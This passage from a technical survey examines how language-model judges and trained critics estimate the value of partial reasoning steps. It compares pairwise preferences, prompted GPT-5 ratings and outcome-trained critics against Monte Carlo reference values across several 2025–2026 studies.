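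On the 500 test pairs, the original models chose the preferred step 57.2% and 73.4% of the time. The preparation raised this to 92.8% and 95.6%, and the three rounds hardly changed it. But the test pairs were all fairly clear cases, because the filtering had removed every pair on which o1's choices were inconsistent or differed from the reward model's. In a more practical test, the final 72-billion-parameter model chose among six candidates at each step while solving the benchmark problems. Its average score rose from 60.6% to 62.4%, but three problems on one small benchmark accounted for more than two-thirds of the gain.

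The training also changed how the model writes. On MATH, the larger model's solutions shrank from 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step grew by more than half. Zhang and colleagues think the judge's preferences partly explain this. A preference for longer steps isn't necessarily a bias, because a correct step that covers more ground leaves less to go wrong and so tends to have a higher value.

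### Is comparing easier than scoring?

Zhang and colleagues chose comparisons because of a check they ran on GPT-4o:

| GPT-4o's task | Consistency | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two next steps | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Score a whole solution | 0.72 | 0.32 |

Neither the preprint nor the conference version gives a sample size, but an agreement gap of 0.56 would be unlikely to arise by chance even with 20 items in each row. However, one task asks GPT-4o to compare single steps, while the other asks it to score whole solutions, which are longer and have more places to go wrong. The gap could come from either difference, and separating their effects would require GPT-4o to also score single steps and compare whole solutions.

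The agreement figures may not be comparable either, since the paper doesn't define them. Random guessing would match a person's choice between two steps half the time, but would match their rating on a scale with several levels much less often. Two judges can also rank a set of solutions identically and still give them different scores.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tests this more cleanly by having GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of chatbot replies both ways. When GPT-5 scored the replies separately from 0 to 100, it gave both the same score in 59.8% of pairs. When it compared them directly, it declared a tie in only 3.9%. Excluding ties, the scores agreed with the reference ratings 75.2% of the time and the comparisons 81.1%. Counting ties as half right made the gap much larger, with 60.5% for scores and 80.6% for comparisons.

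Most of the benefit of direct comparison came from breaking ties. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both replies the same score although their reference ratings differed. When it compared those replies directly, it picked the higher-rated one 78.5% of the time. It could often tell the replies apart, but its scores were too coarse to show the difference.

Matching reference ratings of chatbot replies is different from judging the value of reasoning steps. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) gets closer to value by using simulated control tasks, where the reward each attempt went on to collect is known. Language models were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate when they compared attempts than when they scored them, and the gap was wider for the stronger judge. Their comparisons were close to chance when both attempts had failed and were almost equally bad. Comparing therefore seems easier in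 itself, but nobody knows how much of GPT-4o's gap that explains.

### Picking out a human correction

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) tested step comparisons on 485 questions that require several tools, such as a search engine and a Python interpreter. The model FireFunction-V1 proposed a plan and then one step at a time. Each step contained a thought, a choice of tool and an input for that tool. Human annotators marked each step correct or incorrect and rewrote the incorrect ones before the model continued. This produced 1,731 step labels.

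Sixteen models then chose between the human rewrite and the original step, or declared a tie. Each model saw every pair twice, with the order swapped. It scored 1 on a pair if it chose the rewrite both times, 0 if it chose the original both times, and 0.5 otherwise. A model that always picks the first option therefore scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

o1-preview was the best judge, scoring 80.2%. Mistral Large 2 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o came next with just under 73%, and Llama 3.1 8B came last with 57.6%. The average was 67.5%. These scores combine mistakes with indecision. A judge could score 67.5% by choosing the rewrite in 67.5% of pairs and the original in the rest, or by choosing the rewrite in 35% and never settling on an answer in the other 65%. The scores also don't show how often the order changed a verdict.

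A newer model is still somewhat sensitive to order. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 compared pairs of reasoning chains that led to the same answer, and swapping the order changed its verdict on 15% of pairs. It chose the first chain 50.8% of the time overall, close to an even split, because it favoured the first position on some of these pairs and the second on nearly as many others.

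ToolComp's judges had the most trouble with steps between 60% and 80% of the way through a solution. Nath and colleagues suggest that this is where a model has to combine earlier tool results into the input for the next tool. The judges also often failed when the two steps differed only in the tool input.

The annotators counted a step as correct if it was a reasonable action towards the final answer, so their labels partly reflect progress. But only Monte Carlo values for both the original step and its rewrite would show whether the rewrite raises FireFunction's chance of success.

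### What a preference leaves out

The standard model of noisy comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each option a score s. The probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Adding 5 to both scores does not change how the two steps compare, so methods that estimate scores from comparisons have to set the scores' overall level by convention. For example, *DIAL* (2026), which calibrates language-model judges to human preferences, centres the scores on zero.

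To apply the formula to reasoning steps, one has to decide how s relates to value. A natural choice is the log-odds, s = ln(V / (1 − V)), because the resulting probability has a concrete meaning. Suppose the policy continues once from each step, and exactly one of the two attempts succeeds. The probability that the successful attempt came from A is

V_A(1 − V_B) / [V_A(1 − V_B) + V_B(1 − V_A)]

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log-odds as scores. Here are three pairs of steps:

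| Value of A | Value of B | Preference for A | Both attempts succeed | Both attempts fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 69% | 72% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 69% | 24% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 69% | 2% | 72% |

A judge with perfect knowledge would state the same preference for all three pairs, although the first is nearly sure to lead to a solution and the last is nearly hopeless. The preference also doesn't determine the difference between the two values, which is 0.2 in the middle row and 0.1 in the others. How high the two values are depends on how often both attempts succeed or both fail, and the comparison ignores those cases.

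A bare "A is better" contains even less information. Yu proves that noiseless comparisons stay the same under any transformation of the values that preserves their order, so values of 0.002 for A and 0.001 for B would produce the same verdict as any other pair in which A's value is higher.

Comparing the same two steps again doesn't show how good either one is, but a single outside measurement can. If A has a Monte Carlo value of 0.9, a calibrated 69% preference for A puts B at 0.8. The judge could also describe the level in words. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a judge comparing two complete reasoning paths can also reply that both are equally good or both equally bad. But its verdicts matched those of the majority of experts only 65–67% of the time.

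A preference ranks two steps without giving the value of either, so it can't show whether the better step helped. In the multiplication example, a good judge would prefer adding up thirty-six 25s to writing the line ending in 870, even though both steps lower the value. If these were the best and worst candidates in Zhang and colleagues' loop, DPO would train the model to favour the repeated addition over the other step.

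Training methods often deliberately discard the absolute level of a step's score. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have a judge check steps against a list of criteria instead of comparing them with each other. They then rescale each step's score relative to the same-numbered step in other attempts at the problem, so a step that is equally good in every attempt gets almost no reward. Training collapsed when they left out this rescaling.

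In Landesberg's main dataset, 81% of the variation in reference ratings was between prompts, and only 19% was between replies to the same prompt. If reasoning problems are similar, a state's value depends mainly on how hard the problem is for the policy. Comparing steps from the same state can't reveal that difficulty.

### Calibration for preferences

A judge can also attach a probability to its preference, but it isn't obvious what a calibrated 70% should mean. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the target as the share of people who would choose one reply over the other. That target suits matters of taste, but for reasoning steps it should depend on how the policy continues from each step.

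One could collect the pairs where the judge states a 70% preference for A and check whether A has the higher Monte Carlo value in 70% of them. Or one could run a single continuation from each step in these pairs, keep the pairs in which exactly one succeeded, and check whether A's succeeded in 70% of them. A judge that knows the values are 0.9 for A and 0.8 for the other step should state 100% under the first test and 69% under the second, so the prompt has to specify which probability to give.

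The single-continuation test takes little compute, but if the two steps have values of 0.9 and 0.8, only 26% of the paired runs would count. The Monte Carlo test needs many more continuations. With 20 from each step, the measured difference would have a standard error of 0.11, and the test would rank the steps in the wrong order nearly one time in five.

Most calibration results for preferences come from comparisons of chatbot replies. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 for the probability that one reply was better, the average calibration error was 0.12, compared with 0.27 for probabilities taken from its tokens. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) finds that reasoning before the verdict pushes preferences towards the extremes. GPT-4o's preferences always had the lowest squared error when it didn't reason first. Verdicts from judges that explain their reasoning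 before choosing, such as Zhang and colleagues', may therefore be overconfident when read as probabilities.

No published work appears to check a prompted judge's preferences between reasoning steps against Monte Carlo values. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge's preferences with those of o1 and a model of step correctness, Nath and colleagues used human rewrites, and Yu's known rewards come from control tasks. With 200 continuations from each step, the standard error of the difference between values of 0.9 and 0.8 would fall to 0.035, small enough to order most such pairs correctly. The most informative pairs would include a correct step with a low value and a flawed step with a higher one, because the judge's choice would show whether it was judging correctness or value.

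## GPT-5 and trained critics rating the same partial solutions

Feng and colleagues' trained critic may have beaten their prompted judges because it was trained on outcomes, or because it output a number instead of words. Shan and colleagues' *Bringing Value Models Back* (April 2026) helps separate these explanations. They compared their generative critic, also trained on outcomes, with a conventional trained critic and with GPT-5, which they only prompted. This appears to be the most direct published comparison of prompted and trained judges on unfinished solutions.

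### How the test worked

The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters. It wrote one solution to each of 1,024 problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of competition-style mathematics questions. A program cut each solution at full stops and line breaks, ignoring any inside a formula, and merged short pieces until each had at least 64 tokens. This produced 14,190 states, or about 14 per solution, with pieces averaging about 120 tokens. The policy then wrote 16 continuations from every state to calculate its Monte Carlo value, which served as the reference.

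The prompt gives the judge the problem, the solution so far, and the size and average success rate of the model that will finish it. The judge reasons first, then estimates the probability that this model will succeed, answering in tenths with an integer from 0 to 10. This probability is the partial solution's value in the strict sense, which the Tree of Thoughts instruction does not elicit.

A scale of eleven marks sounds coarse, but it costs very little accuracy. If the ideal ratings fall evenly between the marks, the rounding error is spread evenly from −0.05 to 0.05, and its mean square is

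0.1² / 12 ≈ 0.0008

The errors in this experiment were all more than 60 times as large.

Shan and colleagues trained their generative critic in two stages, starting from the same Qwen3-8B-Base. In the first, GPT-5 rated one unfinished solution for each of 12,800 problems, and the critic learned to imitate its reasoning and ratings. In the second, the policy attempted problems, the critic rated the unfinished attempts, and reinforcement learning rewarded each rating v with

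1 − (Y − v)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt went on to succeed and 0 if it failed. A reply with no readable rating earned nothing. The reward is one minus the Brier penalty, so the critic does best on average by stating the true value.

### The errors

The table gives each judge's mean squared error against the reference values, with and without the two facts about the solver. The square root of each figure is the judge's typical error.

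| Judge | Squared error, solver described | Typical error | Squared error, solver not described | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained | 0.299 | 0.55 | 0.308 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.129 | 0.36 | 0.164 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after imitating GPT-5 | 0.137 | 0.37 | 0.164 | 0.40 |
| The same model after training on outcomes | 0.051 | 0.23 | 0.058 | 0.24 |

The conventional critic scored 0.0666, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.26. This score comes from a separate set of results on how well the critics transfer, in which the generative critic scored 0.0531 instead of 0.051. Shan and colleagues describe only one benchmark built from DeepScaleR, so both sets of results almost certainly use the same 14,190 states, and the small difference between the generative critic's two scores probably reflects a different training run. The fair comparison is within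 the transfer results, where the generative critic's score is 20% lower than the conventional critic's.

Training on outcomes mattered much more than the form of the output. The conventional critic writes no reasoning, yet its squared error was about half of GPT-5's. Letting a trained critic reason first lowered the error by another 0.0135. At least for this policy and these problems, a language model trained on the same kind of data can state values in words about as well as a conventional critic can output them, and somewhat better. This largely answers the question that Feng and colleagues' experiment left open.

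The imitation stage was unnecessary. Training on outcomes alone reached 0.056, though the length of the critic's reasoning fluctuated more. The imitator came close to GPT-5's accuracy with a description of the solver and matched it without one. GPT-5 is far better at mathematics than an 8-billion-parameter model, but that ability seems to have helped little here.

A judge that always answers 5 out of 10 is never off by more than 0.5, so its squared error can't exceed 0.25. The untrained Qwen model's error was higher than that. Whether GPT-5's error of 0.129 is good depends on how the reference values are distributed, because a judge that gave every state the average success rate would have a squared error equal to their variance. If the values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance would be 0.083, and this uninformed judge would be more accurate than GPT-5. If nearly every state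 were either hopeless or certain to succeed, with half of each, the variance would be close to 0.25, and GPT-5 would be much more accurate.

Having the small model finish each partial solution three times and counting the correct answers would have estimated its chances of success better, on average, than GPT-5 did. An estimate from three continuations has an expected squared error of V(1 − V)/3, which is at most 0.083. GPT-5's error against the true values was at least 0.113, even after subtracting the most that noise in the 16-sample reference values could have contributed (0.25/16, or about 0.016). That noise raises every judge's measured error, which makes the ratio between their errors look smaller. GPT-5's measured error was 2.5 times the trained critic's, and without the noise it could be as much as 3.2 times.

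### Ranking and transfer

For each of 1,024 problems, Shan and colleagues generated eight candidate pieces of a solution and estimated a reference value for each piece from 32 continuations. They then counted how often each critic's top-rated candidate had the highest reference value.

| Candidates | Guessing | Conventional critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
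| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

The generative critic's lead is far too large to be due to chance with this many problems. Shan and colleagues write that the lead widens as candidates are added, but it hardly changes in percentage points, going from 11 to 10 to 13. The critics' accuracy relative to guessing does change. With eight candidates, the generative critic picks the best one 2.7 times as often as random guessing would, compared with 1.6 times for the conventional critic.

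With eight candidates, both critics are still wrong about two-thirds of the time or more. Some of these errors are unavoidable because a reference value from 32 continuations has a standard error of up to 0.09, and the best two of eight candidates will often differ by less than that. An integer scale also produces ties. GPT-5 wasn't in this test, and its squared error doesn't show how well it would rank the candidates.

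The critics were trained on DeepScaleR problems. To test them on other datasets, Shan and colleagues built similar benchmarks from MATH500 (easier competition problems), AIME 2024 (harder ones) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Problems | Conventional critic | Generative critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20% |
| MATH500 | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39% |
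| AIME 2024 | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 53% |
| GPQA | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 49% |

The generative critic kept its advantage on every set, and its relative advantage was larger on problems outside the training set. However, the rows can't be used to compare how difficult the sets are. Both critics had lower errors on AIME 2024 than on their training problems, probably because an 8-billion-parameter base model fails most AIME problems whatever it has written so far, so low ratings are usually accurate. The AIME benchmark also contains only 30 problems, with 30 solutions to each, so its states are much less varied than one would expect from their number.

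### From better values to a better policy

Shan and colleagues built their generative critic to help train the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO uses the critic's value as a baseline, so a success counts for more if that value was low. They ran PPO on Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps while the critic continued to learn alongside the policy, and they call the whole system Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC). They compared GenAC with VC-PPO, which uses a pretrained conventional critic, and with two methods that have no critic and whose baseline is the average result of several attempts at the same problem.

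GenAC averaged 51.9% over six benchmarks. GRPO and RLOO, the two methods without a critic, averaged 50.2% and 49.9%. VC-PPO averaged 50.4% in its first run and 51.2% and 50.9% in two further runs, so GenAC is about one point ahead of VC-PPO's three-run average.

| Benchmark | VC-PPO, mean of three runs | GenAC, one run |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.2% | 30.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 71.3% | 74.5% |
| MATH500 | 88.0% | 87.5% |
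| AIME 2025 | 22.0% | 21.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.9% | 54.2% |
| Minerva Math | 43.8% | 43.3% |

Nearly all of the gain is on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have 30 and 40 problems, and it amounts to about one more problem solved on each. The two methods score about the same on the other four sets. The evidence that better values made a better policy is much weaker than the evidence that the values were better, because GenAC was run only once and its gains are concentrated in those 70 problems. Still, GenAC beat every run of the other methods, and Shan and colleagues consider it clearly distinguished from them.

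GenAC also costs about 2.1 times as much per training step as PPO with a conventional critic. For every piece of about 120 tokens that the policy writes, the critic writes about 300 tokens of its own, so it handles 1 + 300/120 = 3.5 tokens for each token from the policy. In Shan and colleagues' accounting, the policy takes 10 units of computation per token and a critic takes 8 units per token that it handles:

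(10 + 8 × 3.5) / (10 + 8) ≈ 2.1

They estimate that VinePPO, the method from Kazemnejad and colleagues that samples continuations instead of using a critic, would use 4.3 times as much compute as PPO if it sampled four continuations per state. GenAC would use less compute if it rated fewer states. With five ratings per solution, it would use about 1.2 times as much as PPO by the same formula, though this is a calculation and not a training result. All the methods ran for the same number of steps, so the comparison doesn't show which would perform best with equal compute.

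In this training, each step's credit was the final outcome minus the critic's value at that point, so an error in the value shifted the credit, but the real outcome still determined its sign. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) uses the same kind of language-model critic but assigns credit from the critic's estimates a short way ahead, without waiting for the final outcome. Errors then enter the credit directly, so the method needs an accurate critic, a requirement acknowledged in the paper. GPT-5's ratings would be a poor choice because their typical error is 0.36, and few single steps change the chance of success by that much.

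### Does the judge need to know the solver?

Shan and colleagues attribute GPT-5's errors to the fact that a partial solution's value depends on the policy, meaning the model that will continue it. Language models have judged finished work well, but there the answer is right or wrong regardless of who wrote it. To rate these partial solutions, GPT-5 had to predict what a much weaker model would do next.

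*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) gives a convenient way to write the problem down. Let v be the rating, V₁ the value under the policy that supplied the judge's training data, and V₂ the value under the policy that will actually continue. Then

v − V₂ = (v − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂)

The first bracket is the judge's own error, and the second is the mismatch between the two policies. A prompted model has no such training data, but V₁ can stand for the value under whatever solver its ratings implicitly assume. If GPT-5 rates partial solutions as if the solver were as strong as itself, the second bracket will be large and positive on hard problems, even if the first is zero.

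*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models, trained judges designed to score steps regardless of which model is solving the problem, consistently overestimated the chance of success. The overestimate was larger when a weaker model wrote the solutions. Calibrating the scores brought the average error close to zero.

Shan and colleagues tested the explanation by adding and removing the description of the solver. Adding it cut GPT-5's squared error from 0.164 to 0.129, so the solver does matter. But every state in the benchmark came from the same policy, and the prompt therefore gave the same two facts each time, with no information about which states were better than others. The most obvious use of these facts was to adjust the overall level of the ratings. If GPT-5's ratings had been 0.19 too high on average, removing that bias would have cut the squared error by 0.19²,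 or 0.036, which is about the size of the whole improvement.

The trained critic did well even without the description, at 0.058, because it had learned about this policy from its outcomes. This fits a stronger version of the explanation, in which a solver's size and average performance describe it poorly and a judge needs to see how it does on actual problems. But a critic also learns other things from outcomes, such as how hard the problems generally are and how to use the scale from 0 to 10, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

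The untrained Qwen model's result fits poorly with the explanation that errors come from a mismatch between the judge and the solver. The model was rating continuations that it would write itself, yet it had the largest error of all. This is weak evidence, because base models are bad at following instructions and this one may have handled the prompt poorly. Still, rating its own continuations was evidently not enough to make its estimates accurate.

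*V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the solver more fully, using 256 past questions, each marked with whether the solver got it right. An embedding model converts the questions into lists of numbers, and a small predictor uses the record to estimate the solver's chance of answering a new question correctly. V0 rates only the starting state, before the solver has written anything. On questions that weren't in its training data, its AUROC for a given solver was between 0.69 and 0.71 across three models. A conventional value model trained alongside each solver scored 0.51 to 0.56, barely better than guessing.

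V0 also predicted which of two checkpoints (versions of one model saved at different points in training) would do better on a given question. It was right 80% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. A judge that ignored the solver would give both checkpoints the same rating.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that a predictor can reduce its error by inferring the solver's overall strength from the record and ignoring the question. To discourage this, they added a training objective that compares different questions for the same solver, where knowing its overall strength doesn't help. GPT-5 could similarly rely on the average success rate in Shan and colleagues' prompt, so its improvement from 0.164 to 0.129 doesn't necessarily mean that it judged any individual state better relative to the others.

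One could test the explanation more sharply by asking GPT-5 to rate the same states twice, once for the small model's chance of success and once for its own, and comparing each rating with a Monte Carlo estimate. If its errors were much smaller for its own continuations, the main difficulty would be predicting how the small model performs.

### Can a single pass compute a value?

As a second explanation, Shan and colleagues argue that some value functions are too complex for a conventional critic to compute in a single pass through the text, and that a critic needs to write out intermediate reasoning.

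A language model processes text through a fixed stack of layers, handling all tokens in parallel within each layer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that this limits what one pass can compute. If the precision of the model's arithmetic grows only logarithmically with input length, everything it can compute in one pass lies in a class called TC⁰. This class contains problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth for all input lengths and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially. According to a recent overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put models that write no intermediate reasoning inside TC⁰.

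Feng and Zhong (2023) make the link to values in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, using a game built on a logic circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates in which earlier gates feed later ones. At each turn the player picks a gate, and if its inputs are known, its output is filled in. The player wins if the final gate's output is true. The rules are simple, and the best strategy is simply to keep picking unfilled gates whose inputs are known. But the value of the starting position is 1 if the final output is true and 0 if it is false, and the only known general way to find out which is to work through the circuit layer by layer.

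Evaluating a circuit is P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. Complexity theorists widely believe that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all such problems. If so, no fixed stack of layers can compute the starting value for every circuit in this game. The same limit applies to a conventional critic.

A transformer can solve more problems when it writes intermediate steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that, under mild assumptions about its architecture, a model allowed a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. A logarithmic number of steps adds only slightly to what the model can do in one pass.

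The proofs are sound, but their setting differs considerably from the benchmark. Feng and Zhong prove their result for the *optimal* value function, the chance of winning with perfect play, whereas a critic estimates the value for one particular policy. In the circuit game, the simple strategy is already optimal, so its value is just as hard to compute. But nothing shows that Qwen's chances of solving competition problems have the same structure. The game is built to contain a hard computation, and Feng and Zhong note that their ordering, with values hardest to represent, fails for some other decision problems. They do report the same ordering in four simulated robotics tasks, where small networks approximated values less accurately than they approximated actions or the rules of motion.

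The theorems also concern exact answers in the worst case, for inputs that can grow without limit. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* notes that its results don't prevent a model from solving hard problems of modest size. A critic on this benchmark reads at most a few thousand tokens and needs only to be roughly right on average. A function that no shallow network can compute exactly may still be easy to approximate on the inputs that occur in practice. Many unfinished solutions contain an obvious mistake or an obviously good approach, and a critic that recognises these will have a low average error.

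The generative critic also has too little room for the reasoning that the theory requires. It writes about 300 tokens, with a limit of 1,024, while the policy's full solutions run from about 1,000 tokens at the start of training to about 4,000 later. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning should lengthen with the problem, and that practical limits cut it short. The critic seems to be inspecting the work so far. In the one example they print, the solution dismisses a valid answer partway through, and the critic's rating falls from 0.6 to 0.1 after it points out the mistake. The critic appears to judge whether the step is correct and use that judgement to estimate value. Training on outcomes should encourage this whenever the policy rarely recovers from such mistakes.

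The limits of a single pass can't explain GPT-5's errors, because GPT-5 reasons before it answers. If those limits were the main problem on this benchmark, GPT-5 should have beaten the conventional critic, but its squared error was about twice the critic's.

The explanation is more plausible for the gap between the two trained critics. Shan and colleagues trained both kinds in five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The generative critic was more accurate at every size and improved steadily as it grew. The conventional critic didn't improve reliably with size, even though they tried several learning rates and two lengths of training. A limit on what one pass can express would produce that pattern, but so would a training method that makes poor use of the network. Other researchers have found conventional critics hard to train for reasons unrelated to complexity.

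*Start Classifying* (2026) supports the second reading. It keeps a single-pass critic and changes only the last layer and the training objective, so that the critic spreads its prediction over 101 possible values instead of outputting one number. Both versions predicted success from 7,680 partial solutions to AIME 2024 problems, with reference values estimated from 256 continuations of each. The new version's Brier score was 19.4% lower and its ECE 18.4% lower. It still had a fixed number of layers and wrote no reasoning, so it remained in TC⁰. These results can't be compared directly with the 20% reduction Shan and colleagues found on DeepScaleR, because the policies and states differ, but a better training objective can evidently bring gains of a similar size. A fair test of the complexity argument would compare this critic with the generative one on the same states.

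### Miscalibrated or uninformative?

GPT-5's squared error doesn't show what kind of mistakes it made. Suppose half the states have a value of 0.1 and the other half 0.8. A judge that always answers 0.5 has a squared error of 0.125, close to GPT-5's 0.129. A judge that answers 0.6 for the low-value states and 0.8 for the high-value ones has the same error, but recalibration could repair only this second judge's ratings.

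Judging by the effect of describing the solver, at least some of GPT-5's error may have been of this repairable kind, but how much would remain after recalibration is unknown. The existing ratings are enough to find out. One could use half of the problems to calculate the average reference value for each of GPT-5's eleven possible answers, replace the answers with those averages on the other half, and measure the error again. An AUROC or a correlation would also help.

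GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and no published work appears to have repeated the test with a later model. The closest evidence is about whole problems instead of unfinished solutions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open mathematical conjectures and stated its chance of solving each one. Its probabilities were useful for ranking the conjectures but "badly wrong as literal success probabilities". The model kept only conjectures to which it gave at least a 50% chance, so the result doesn't cover low ratings, and only 87 conjectures remained in the final analysis. Because the model was forecasting its own work, its errors can't be explained by unfamiliarity with another solver. If GPT-5's ratings of unfinished solutions went wrong in the same way, they ranked them better than a typical error of 0.36 suggests.

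## How accurate the trained critics are

On Shan and colleagues' benchmark, the conventional critic's squared error was about half of GPT-5's. How poorly this reflects on GPT-5 depends on how accurate such critics are. Experiments from 2026 suggest that trained critics can estimate fairly well how hard a problem is for the policy, but that their estimates often carry little information about the particular solution they are rating.

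### The State Value Estimation Benchmark

Chen and colleagues built the State Value Estimation Benchmark to compare ways of estimating values during reinforcement learning. Its first mathematics set has about 1,000 problems and 5,000 states, taken from random points in solutions by the policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The reference values are Monte Carlo values from 20 continuations. They kept only problems that the policy solves between 10% and 80% of the time. This makes the test harder, because a critic can't score well just by giving low ratings to problems the policy never solves.

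The simplest estimate they tested is the group average. The policy attempts a problem 40 times, and every state in that problem gets the overall success rate, regardless of the solution so far. To test a PPO critic, they froze the policy and trained a critic of the same size on its solutions. They measured the critic's error on data it hadn't seen, as in the first pass of a training run, and on the data it had learned from. The table gives mean absolute errors.

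| Estimate | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.164 | 0.215 |
| PPO critic, unseen data | 0.161 to 0.169 | 0.220 |
| PPO critic, its own training data | 0.152 to 0.158 | 0.198 |
| Numca | 0.136 | 0.217 |

(The ranges cover two training settings. The critic did slightly better when it learned from final outcomes alone than when its targets partly relied on its own later estimates.)

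On unseen data, the critic was no better than the group average. Chen and colleagues plotted the difference between the two estimates and found it clustered around zero, so the critic was giving nearly the same value to every state in a problem. They describe the critic as degenerating, which is a little harsh, because the group average uses 40 finished attempts at the problem being rated and the critic had none for unseen data. The critic seems to have learned to recognise difficult problems, which is useful, but it would give almost no help to a search program choosing between two partial solutions to the same problem.

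Numca, the heuristic in the last row, uses the numbers in a solution as milestones. If several attempts at 36 × 25 so far contain 750 and 120 and no other new numbers, Numca treats them as the same state and averages their outcomes. It beat the trained critic in mathematics but failed on the science questions, which are multiple choice and contain few numbers.

Chen and colleagues also compared these methods with small Monte Carlo samples, using a policy with 3 billion parameters. On the same kind of mathematics problem, the error was 0.223 with one continuation and 0.133 with two. The PPO critic's error was 0.159, even though it was tested on its own training data. Two continuations also had a lower error than the critic in the benchmark's other four subject areas.

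None of the methods tested was a prompted language model, so the benchmark doesn't show whether stated values would do better or worse. Its figures also can't be compared with GPT-5's typical error of 0.36, because that was the square root of a squared error and was measured on different states and a different policy.

### How much of the error is noise

Part of every error in the table comes from noise in the reference values. When these are estimated from 20 continuations, even a perfect judge would have an average error of 0.088 on states with a true value of 0.5, and 0.051 on states with a true value of 0.1.

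A judge's own error and the noise don't simply add up, since they sometimes cancel. If both are roughly bell-shaped and independent, their squares add. Taking the worst case, where every state has a value of 0.5, the errors without noise would be about

group average: √(0.164² − 0.088²) ≈ 0.14

Numca: √(0.136² − 0.088²) ≈ 0.10

So noise accounts for only a small part of the error for both the group average and the critic that matched it. Noise also makes Numca's advantage look smaller. Numca's measured error is 17% lower than the group average's, but the true difference could be about 25%.

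### Larger critics and broader training data

The critics in that benchmark were small, and the way they were trained may have limited their accuracy. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained critics for policies with 1.5 to 397 billion parameters and identified two faults in the usual training procedure.

Engineers normally train a new critic on solutions from the policy as it is before reinforcement learning. For the 35-billion-parameter model, only 5.0% of those solutions longer than 24,000 tokens were right. After the policy had trained for 1,600 steps, 61.8% of its solutions of that length were right. A critic trained only on the early solutions could easily learn that long ones fail, and would then underestimate the later policy's long solutions. Shen and colleagues therefore added solutions from policies of different strengths.

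The other fault is in the optimisation. The new output layer has only 2,048 parameters, but it accounted for over 99% of the squared size of the first updates. Training software usually scales down the whole update when it exceeds a fixed limit, so the rest of the network learned very slowly. The team started the layer with smaller weights and raised the limit.

The resulting critics seem informative. Their ratings of unattempted problems rose with the average result of separate attempts. Towards the end of training, the critics explained between 31% and 67% of the variance in their targets. Even perfect values can't explain all the variance in outcomes, because some of it is due to luck. In the multiplication example from the first section, the true values explain only 30%. The critics' figures may overstate their accuracy, because Shen and colleagues may have calculated them against targets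 that mix the real outcome with the critic's own later estimates, as they did in a related table.

The 67% came from a run with one attempt per problem, and a run with eight attempts per problem reached 37%. With eight attempts, the program discarded problems on which all of them succeeded or all failed, and those are the easiest to predict. The difference therefore probably doesn't mean that one critic was much better.

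Shen and colleagues report that their 397-billion-parameter critic had a lower training loss than their 35-billion-parameter critic. The larger critic also trained on 60% more text, and the two critics rated different solutions. The lower loss doesn't establish that the larger critic is more accurate, because a policy that nearly always succeeds is easier to predict.

These critics helped train better policies. With one attempt per problem, the 35-billion-parameter model trained with a critic averaged 80.9% over seven benchmarks, while the better of two methods without a critic peaked at 70.4% and then declined. This is indirect evidence of the critics' accuracy, because Shen and colleagues didn't compare the critics' values partway through solutions with Monte Carlo values.

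### A probe that beat a separate critic

A separate critic may be unnecessary if the policy already contains the information needed to estimate values. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, tested this with a hidden-state probe as part of a training method called POISE. On DAPO-Math, a set of competition-style problems, the probe had a mean absolute error of 0.141, compared with 0.262 for a separate critic. The probe's estimates also correlated more strongly with the reference values, at 0.870 compared with 0.676 for the critic.

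Both were predicting the value of the starting state, which is how often the policy, Qwen3-4B, solves a given problem from the beginning. The reference was its success rate over eight attempts. Because the predictions were for the starting state, the result is not direct evidence of which partial solutions are promising.

The probe also had more information than the critic. The critic, a full copy of Qwen3-4B with a new output layer, received only the problem. The probe received the policy's activations at the end of the problem and at the end of its reasoning in one complete attempt, along with three measures of how uncertain the policy was about each next token. Choi and colleagues trained the probe to predict the results of *other* attempts at the same problem, so that it wouldn't just learn to grade the attempt it was given. But even one attempt is a good guide to how hard the problem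 is for the policy.

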